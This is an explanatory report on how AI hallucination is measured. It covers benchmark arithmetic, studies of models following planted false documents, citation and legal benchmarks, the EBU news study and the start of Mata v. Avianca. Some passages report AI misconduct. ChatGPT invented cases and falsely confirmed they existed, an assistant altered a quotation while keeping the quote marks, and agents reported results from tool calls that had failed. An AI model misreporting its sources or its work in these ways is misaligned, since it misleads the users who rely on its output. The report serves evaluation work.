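Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to penalize wrong guesses more heavily. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

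The model gets no tools or documents. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to make clear if it doesn't know, because admitting that is better than giving a wrong answer. The instructions don't state the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to judge how cautious to be.

A second language model then grades each reply by comparing it with the answer key. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the answer in the key is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grader marks the reply as not attempted.

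Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

benchmark hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. An error lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, so answering helps on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the launch paper.

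### Three error rates for one model

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave an answer to about 91% of them. Its "hallucination rate" could be any of three numbers:

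| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Answers given | 12 / 91 | 13% |
| Questions it did not get right | 12 / 21 | 57% |

These figures ignore partial answers, but including them would make little difference. The first and last rates depend only on accuracy and net score, and counting partial answers as answers could lower the middle rate only to 12%. Rounding matters more, because the published scores are whole numbers and the last rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

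For someone reading an answer from Fable 5.2, the relevant figure is the 13%, which is the chance that the answer is wrong if the question is about as hard as those in the test. The 57%, the benchmark's hallucination rate, is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one. That figure is useful to a developer who wants the model to decline more often.

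Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, had the lowest benchmark hallucination rate of any model, at 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which misleadingly sounds like a share of everything it answers.

Converting the rate requires knowing Carbon's accuracy. Voss adds that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy, so its accuracy must be at least 45%. It can't be much above 66%, because its net score would then have been among the top three. Within that range, Carbon gave a wrong answer to about 1.4% to 2.3% of all questions, and between 2% and 5% of its answers were wrong. It left between a third and just over half of the questions without a full answer. Fable 5.2 thus gives more correct answers than Carbon but also far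 more wrong ones, so the choice between them depends on how much harm an error would do.

A model's settings can also change its hallucination rate. When Google announced Carbon in October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, the previous Gemini 4 model. The headline results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were for Carbon's high reasoning setting, which may explain why the medium setting later had a lower rate.

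A low benchmark hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. In the results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so Haiku gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or 22% of all questions, and GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49% of all questions. Of the answers each model gave, about 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku declined much more often, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly, so its answers were no more reliable.

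The rate can get worse even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones it now declines to answer. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its wrong answers would stay at 12%, so its benchmark hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20). This affects rankings because accuracy on this test makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The extra accuracy would add 0.10 points to Fable 5.2's index score and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14, for a net loss of 0.04 points.

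Published hallucination rates are easy to misread, but simple arithmetic can expose the mistake. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. The figures don't fit that definition, because a model that gets 54% of all questions right can get at most 46% of its answers wrong. If the 88% applies to the 46% of questions the model didn't get right, the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Subtracting those from the 54% it got right gives a net score of 13 or 14, which is consistent with the 13 reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

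### How scores have changed

Newer models have not always made fewer closed-book errors. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 (the safety and performance report that accompanies the model) gave results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. Accuracy rose from 47% for the older o1 to 59% for o3, which reasons at greater length, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

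That is only part of the explanation. If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%, but the error rate among answers was also higher for o3, at 36% compared with 25%. The extra answers were worse on average than the ones o1 gave, as one would expect if o3 was attempting questions it had learned less about.

When Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three models got more questions right than wrong, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13. In later standings, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, more than twice the next best score. Artificial Analysis then reported scores of 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. Before changing the questions, the company ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43.

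Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower on the new version. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier scores, but the comparison probably understates the improvement.

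The error rates below come from the published accuracies and either the net scores or the benchmark hallucination rates, leaving out partial answers:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Benchmark hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 94% | 43% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 94% | 39% | 86% |
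| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 91% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 91% | 13% | 57% |

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, the error rate among answers fell from 46% to 13% while coverage rose from 67% to 91%. Anthropic's models improved by getting more questions right, not by declining more often. Among the questions they didn't get right, the share they answered wrongly stayed roughly similar, at 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 57% for Fable 5.2. (These two rates aren't quite comparable, since the questions that a more accurate model still misses probably include a higher proportion of near misses and faulty answer keys.) By contrast, the benchmark hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Carbon, which must mostly be because Carbon declines to answer much more often.

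The error rate of Anthropic's models has fallen while their coverage has risen, which counts against the claim that fabrication will keep such systems from ever becoming AGI. However, the evidence covers only short questions with a single answer, and a 13% error rate is still too high for a reference work.

Another test gave a similar result. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that on its FACTS benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models answered from memory, and 55% fewer when they could search.

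### Whether the wording gives a guess away

An error rate of 13% would do less harm if the wrong answers sounded unsure. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using five models with publicly available parameters, including two of Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

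Researchers asked models 142 factual questions in two forms. The complete form named the subject, as in a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The incomplete form left the subject out, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response to an incomplete question is to ask who is meant. The models did so, or declined to answer, only about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or named the subject the model had assumed.

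Sadi and colleagues then looked for hedges, such as "I think" or "might", that the models had used unprompted. Across both forms of question, 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, so a hedge is a good reason to check an answer. But 40% of the unhedged answers were also wrong, so the lack of a hedge is little reassurance.

They measured how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer sounds less certain than every right one, and 0.5 means that wording is no better than chance at telling them apart.

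The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a wrong answer is paired at random with a right one, only the wrong answer is hedged in 22% of pairs, only the right one is hedged in 8%, and the other 70% are ties. If each tie counts as half, hedging identifies the wrong answer in 57% of pairs, a score of 0.57. Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 when they included a third category for emphatic wording such as "definitely". The internal doubt signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in a Gemma model scored about 0.73, though on different questions, so models may have more information about their own uncertainty than they put into words.

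The result may not apply to the leading commercial systems, which Sadi and colleagues didn't test. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model told to be concise may leave out hedges. Their coding of hedges was also somewhat unreliable. The two coders agreed only moderately at first, then reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed completely.

### How closed-book tests mislead

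The questions in these tests are deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure enough were difficult. Fable 5.2 should therefore make fewer errors on ordinary questions, and its 13% doesn't predict how it would do on them. Selecting questions this way can also distort comparisons between models. If testers keep a question because certain models got it wrong, the test is harder for those models than for a newer one that wasn't used in the selection.

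An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose a model by its overall rank could have missed the one that did best in health.

A second problem is faulty questions and answer keys. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had such errors. These have little effect on the score of a model that gets half the questions wrong, but they can make up a large share of a very good model's measured errors. If 2% of the keys in AA-Omniscience were wrong and Fable 5.2 answered those questions correctly, a sixth of its apparent errors would be the testers' mistakes. Carbon was marked wrong on only about 2% of questions, so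 faulty keys could account for nearly all of its apparent errors.

Sadi and colleagues had this problem. Fourteen of their 142 questions came from a multiple-choice exam and referred to answer options that the models never saw. When the models answered these questions anyway, the graders marked 92% of the replies wrong, even for the supposedly complete versions. Without those questions, the error rate among answers to complete questions drops from 39% to 34%.

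Graders make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis chose a Gemini model as its first grader because that model agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did. But the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published are inconsistent. An answer of 100.2 million counts as correct when the key is 100 million, while 28.1 million counts as only partially correct when the key is 28. Partially correct answers neither gain nor lose points in the net score, but grading an answer as partially correct rather than wrong lowers the benchmark's hallucination rate.

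Artificial Analysis (2026) has since changed graders. It reported that an August update to the grading behind its Intelligence Index changed most models' scores by less than a point and one model's by 2.7 points. A grading change alone can therefore move a model's score by more than the gap between first and second place.

Human graders can also be wrong, and close agreement between them may only mean that they are making the same mistake. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two people graded an overlapping set of answers and agreed on 92.5% of them. But both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, when the rules said to count them as abstentions. The researchers changed 247 labels after an audit assisted by an AI model.

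If test questions become public, a model may encounter them in training and memorize the answers. This is why Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the original questions and later removed them from the test. It also compared the published and private questions in version 1.1 across 86 models. Net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the published questions are representative, but weaker evidence against leaks into training data, because the company made the comparison when version 1.1 launched, before developers had much time to train on its newly published questions.

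Small differences in score may also be due to which questions happened to be included. For a model like Fable 5.2, a set of 3,000 questions gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points on the net score. A single topic has only about 70 questions, so the margin of error on accuracy is more than 9 points.

To find out how a model performs in a particular job, people will usually learn more from a private set of questions taken from that job. Each question should have one short, checked answer, and the instructions should tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Grading a sample by hand also helps, especially the answers marked wrong. Recording how many answers were correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted lets people calculate whichever error rate they need.

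## Testing a model that has the right document in front of it

A model that doesn't know a fact can only guess or abstain, so giving it a document that contains the fact prevents many errors, but not all. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025), a large study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, includes an example from May 2025. A Dutch broadcaster asked Microsoft's Copilot who the pope was, and Copilot named Francis, though the same answer gave the date of his death, 21 April 2025.

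A model combines the document's words with its own parameters in a single calculation, rather than looking up the fact in the document. Components called attention heads carry information forward from earlier words, while other parts of the network contribute associations learned in training. The document and the training usually agree. When they don't, the answer follows whichever has the stronger influence, and it sounds equally confident either way.

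Some attention heads mainly pass on remembered facts and others mainly pass on text from the context, according to research cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). But *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changed slightly.

A model can therefore make faithfulness errors by relying on its memory over the document, using the wrong passage, or merging two similar passages. If the document doesn't contain what the user asked for, the model can also make up a plausible answer, as it does in closed-book use.

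### When the document contradicts the model's memory

Researchers test whether a model relies more on the document or on its training by giving it a document that contradicts what it learned in training. The document is usually false, so an answer faithful to it is usually wrong. A model that doesn't follow the document makes a faithfulness error if the user wanted to know what the document contains, but gives the better answer if the user wanted the truth.

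Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, a single sentence with a wrong answer came before the question. In another, the model first gave its own answer, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models to rely on their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

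| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

One sentence nearly always changed the answers of the three commercial models at the top of the table. Most models were less likely to change their answer when the conversation already contained one, especially on famous subjects. GPT-5.5 switched to the planted answer for 95% of the obscure subjects but 71% of the famous ones. The instructions mattered most. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five gave the planted answer essentially every time.

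These models initially answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer for the document to override. That is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer for 98% of the questions it had originally gotten right in another version of the test, which included its earlier answer in the same message.

Whoever sets up a system has to choose between two risks. A model that always follows its documents will repeat their mistakes, while one that rejects documents that conflict with its training data will sometimes reject correct ones. The second risk is serious when the document is newer than the training data, as with a revised drug dose or a change in the law.

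Earlier experiments seem to conflict on how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept to their learned answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how coherent the false passages were. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence directly.

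Some smaller models more often answer from memory instead of from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the capital they remembered 30% of the time. The figure was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for company founders, partly because the smaller models didn't know the founders.

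Larger models relied more on memory. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models rely more on the document, but made the standard chat versions of Ministral-3 rely more on memory. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more, so a test that uses one wording is a poor guide to how the same model will treat documents in another product.

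### Long inputs and similar passages

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted other text between the false statement and the question, to see whether the statement lost its influence. With 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) about plant cells in between, an older model called Pythia-2.8B gave the planted answer in 93% of its replies, up from 29%. Newer models often became less likely to give it. The same amount of unrelated text lowered the rate by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. It isn't clear why the families differ.

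Similar text was more disruptive. When the inserted text consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, Pythia models of almost every size gave the planted answer less often as the text got longer. This shows that passages resembling the right one can interfere with a model's use of it. It is weaker evidence that models blend passages, because Fouilhé and colleagues counted only the planted and remembered answers, not answers that named a third country's capital.

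These inputs contained at most about a thousand tokens of added text, while current models accept whole books. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) placed material at the beginning, middle and end of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The 204 questions asked for a metric that the target document didn't contain, so the correct answer was that it was missing. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

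A model may also invent content when a file is missing or a tool fails. An agent may describe an attachment that never arrived, or report results from a search that returned an error. HALC-Bench is only a rough guide to this problem, because its documents exist and lack just one figure. Public controlled tests of invented tool results are hard to find. Anyone setting up an agent can run a crude test by mentioning an attachment in the prompt without including the file.

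### Summaries that add something

Summarizing a document looks like the easiest case, since everything the model needs is in the text. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on this task since 2023. Its first test used 1,000 short documents, and by August 2025 the best models had error rates below 1%, according to a copy of the rankings kept by Ecosyste.ms. So many models scored near the top that the test no longer separated them well.

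Vectara therefore built a harder test in late 2025, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. They range from a personal essay about panic attacks to a technical manual on how a chip starts up. Vectara instructs the model to summarize each article using only the passage, without inferring anything. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

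The lowest error rate at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Error rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

One possible reason a small model beats much stronger ones is that stronger models draw more inferences and add more background. These additions may be true, and readers might welcome them in ordinary use, but here they break the instructions. The detector could also explain part of the result. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's own researchers acknowledge limitations in automatic detection and propose a different judge that uses examples of hallucinations marked by people.

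The rate is the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported claim. If a summary makes ten claims and each has the same independent chance of being unsupported, a 13.6% rate corresponds to about a 1.5% chance for each claim. Longer summaries will therefore tend to have a higher rate even if that chance stays the same.

A model could also lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and publishes the share of articles each model summarized. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, another test with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, judges disqualify a reply that doesn't properly address the request, even if the document supports everything in it.

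### Real sources that don't support the claim

People often want an answer with citations instead of a summary. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such answers, using 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Some of the legal questions come from Stanford's test of legal research tools. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources.

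The researchers sampled 100 conversations in each of the three subjects other than programming and checked up to five claims from every reply. An automatic judge searched the web, opened the full text of the cited source where it could, and decided whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim failed if either answer was no. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the SimpleQA paper, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

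On the questions about academic research, the share of claims that failed was:

| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Claim not supported by the source | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources, but it did much less to make their claims match the sources they cited. With search on, about three quarters of Opus 4.5's failed claims and nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's correctly cited a real source, so someone who only checks that the references exist would miss most of the errors.

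Across all four subjects, search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60% to 30% and GPT-5.2's from 54% to 38%. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

These rates probably overstate how often a model misreports a document it has read. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files directly from search results, so they may have cited papers without seeing the full text. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedia-style pages, which could explain much of the gap between their rates. The questions are also deliberately difficult, and both models are about a year old.

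A model's earlier replies also become part of its context, so a mistake in the first reply can influence the next one. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies turned up again later in the conversation. In programming, however, hallucinations became less common in later turns, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### What assistants did with the news

The study that recorded Copilot's answer about the pope is one of the largest international tests of its kind. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published it in October 2025. That May and June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

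The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. News reports often quote this figure, which covers factual errors along with missing or irrelevant links, opinion presented as fact, and too little context for a non-expert. Of all the answers, 20% had significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, and 31% had significant sourcing problems.

Gemini did by far the worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Nearly all of that gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72% of its answers. The four were almost level on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

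Many of the errors involved time. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. When assistants were asked about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had risen from report to report, 47% of the answers had significant problems other than sourcing. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The assistants appear to have blended similar passages in these cases, but they did their own searching and nobody controlled what they found.

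Assistants also rewrote quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and left it in quotation marks. The meaning is the same, but a journalist who copied the quote would publish words the union leader did not say.

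The raters were journalists judging how assistants had used their own employers' work, and the EBU is campaigning for AI companies to be held accountable for such errors. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but another group of raters might have been more lenient about sourcing or tone.

The BBC had run a smaller study about six months earlier, and comparing only the BBC's own answers gives some idea of the trend. The share with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller fall in the share with significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The earlier study used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

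The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a later round doesn't seem to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news. The study is still good evidence of what free assistants did in mid-2025, but their models have changed several times since.

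### Legal work that loses all credit for a hallucination

In May 2026, Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released a benchmark that resembles work at a law firm. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's files and must produce a document for review. LawNext (2026) describes a sample task about a fictional $458 million takeover. The agent must search eight major contracts and other papers for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, then write a memo for the deal team and the board. Graders check the memo against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files.

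Grading a memo against a list of criteria is a good way to find omissions, but not fabrications. A memo could identify all nine issues and then describe a tenth that appears in none of the contracts. Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in July 2026. At launch, the benchmark gave credit for a task only if the work met every criterion, but it had no separate check for hallucinations. Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 14.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026).

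Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds such a check, in which graders compare each piece of work with the task's files and classify any hallucination as material or minor. A material hallucination would mislead the reader on a substantive point, while a minor one is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. Any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the fraction of three AI judges who find that the work meets every criterion.

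The benchmark has 120 private tasks across 24 areas of law. In early December 2026, the results included:

| Model, at its highest listed setting | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

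Among the top 15 entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also had the most material hallucinations, so a law firm that chose by the criteria alone would have picked the model most likely to mislead it.

The scores are low mostly because a model has to meet every criterion, so they don't mean that four out of five pieces of legal work contained fabrications. A model that met each of 57 criteria independently with a probability of 94.4% would meet all of them only about 4% of the time. Astra for Law, an OpenAI model, had about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks, so the new rule can have lowered its score by at most about three points. The loss could be much larger for Muse Spark 1.3.

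Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* scores models on Harvey's tasks without the hallucination rule. In its November results, Muse Wonder scored 23.75% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.25%, but their order is reversed on LAB-AA. We would expect the rule to have this effect, but Vals AI also uses different judges and software, so the rule may not be the only cause. LAB-AA has 120 tasks, which gives its top score a margin of error of about seven points, so even Astra for Law's lead isn't certain.

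Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed-book standings on AA-Omniscience, but here it had more than ten times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. Knowing a lot and sticking to the documents seem to be fairly separate abilities, so a model with a good closed-book score still needs to be tested with documents.

Models still make errors when the answer is in the context, which lends some support to the claim that hallucination will keep systems like these from becoming AGI. But one material hallucination in roughly 30 long legal tasks is a low rate, and it shows that a model can do demanding work from documents with few serious fabrications. Other leading models had much higher rates, which suggests that a low rate depends on how developers train and set up a model, and doesn't come automatically with general ability.

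### Checking an output claim by claim

Models still make errors when they have access to the facts, and the error rate varies widely by model and setting. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds in which the evaluator knows every fact. Across its 12 hardest settings, the average hallucination rate ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.5 to 39.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 12.5% in one setting and 92.3% in another. An organization that wants to know how a system will handle its documents therefore has to check some of the outputs itself.

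The basic method is to split an output into single claims, trace each claim to a passage in the source, and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent. The checker then grades how much harm each error could do. Suppose a model has to summarize this invented report:

> The Harrow Street clinic opened in March 2021. In 2025 it treated 4,200 patients, up from 3,800 in 2024. The average wait fell from 31 days to 26. The manager said that a nurse hired in January had "probably helped". Funding runs until June 2027, and the council has not decided whether to renew it.

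The model writes:

> The Harrow Street clinic treated 4,200 patients in 2025, about 11% more than the year before. The average wait fell to 26 days because the clinic hired another nurse. Patient satisfaction also improved. The council has renewed the clinic's funding beyond June 2027.

The second sentence contains two claims, one about the wait and one about its cause, which need separate marks. The reader might be a doctor deciding whether to refer patients who need years of treatment.

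| Claim | Passage in the report | Mark | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic treated 4,200 patients in 2025 | "treated 4,200 patients" | Supported | – |
| That was about 11% more than in 2024 | 4,200 and 3,800 | Supported, by calculation | – |
| The average wait fell to 26 days | "from 31 days to 26" | Supported | – |
| The new nurse caused the fall | "probably helped" | Absent | Minor |
| Patient satisfaction improved | None | Absent | Material |
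| The council has renewed the funding | "has not decided" | Contradicted | Material |

The claim about the nurse is marked absent because the report contains only a weaker version of it, a manager's guess that the nurse was one of the causes. The claim about satisfaction might be true, but the report gives no reason to believe it. The mistake about funding is the most serious because the doctor's patients could lose their treatment halfway through. Severity depends on the reader, so the claim about the nurse would also be material for a council deciding whether to pay for more nurses.

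Three of the six claims fail, and two of the failures are material. A test that counts claims would record an error rate of 50% for this summary, and one that counts whole summaries would record 100%. Under the LAB-AA rule, the summary would score zero even if the mistake about funding were the only one. Anyone comparing rates from different tests needs to know what each one counted.

The checker should search the whole source for each claim, not just the passage the model cites, because a model can cite the wrong passage for a true claim. More detailed labels help to find out which errors recur. For example, the toolkit that the BBC and EBU published alongside the news study has separate categories for invented links and for articles credited to the wrong publisher.

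Tracing claims back to the source misses what the output left out. If the model had omitted the sentence about funding, every remaining claim could have been supported and the doctor would still have been misled. To catch omissions, the checker has to list in advance the points the reader needs, as Harvey's criteria do. Tracing also misses errors in the source itself.

Checking claims by hand is slow. Two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, because they had to understand the cited papers first. They agreed on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases. The automatic judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9%, at a small fraction of the cost. A sensible compromise is to have a model split the output into claims and propose a passage for each, and have a person read those passages. The person should look hardest at the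 claims the model marked as supported, since errors there would otherwise reach the reader.

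## Checking citations, case law and statistics in professional work

Checking a legal brief, a journal article or a consultant's report differs from checking a summary because the checker has to find the source first, and it may not exist. Much of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from courts, where opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each other's citations and judges explain in public what went wrong.

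### From Mata v. Avianca to more than 2,000 decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and in March 2023 Mata's side filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the lawyer asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT's output confirmed that it was and claimed that the main legal databases carried it. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and when the judge demanded copies, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated.

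In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) quotes his reasoning that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel also found bad faith, because the lawyers kept defending the cases after Avianca said they didn't exist.

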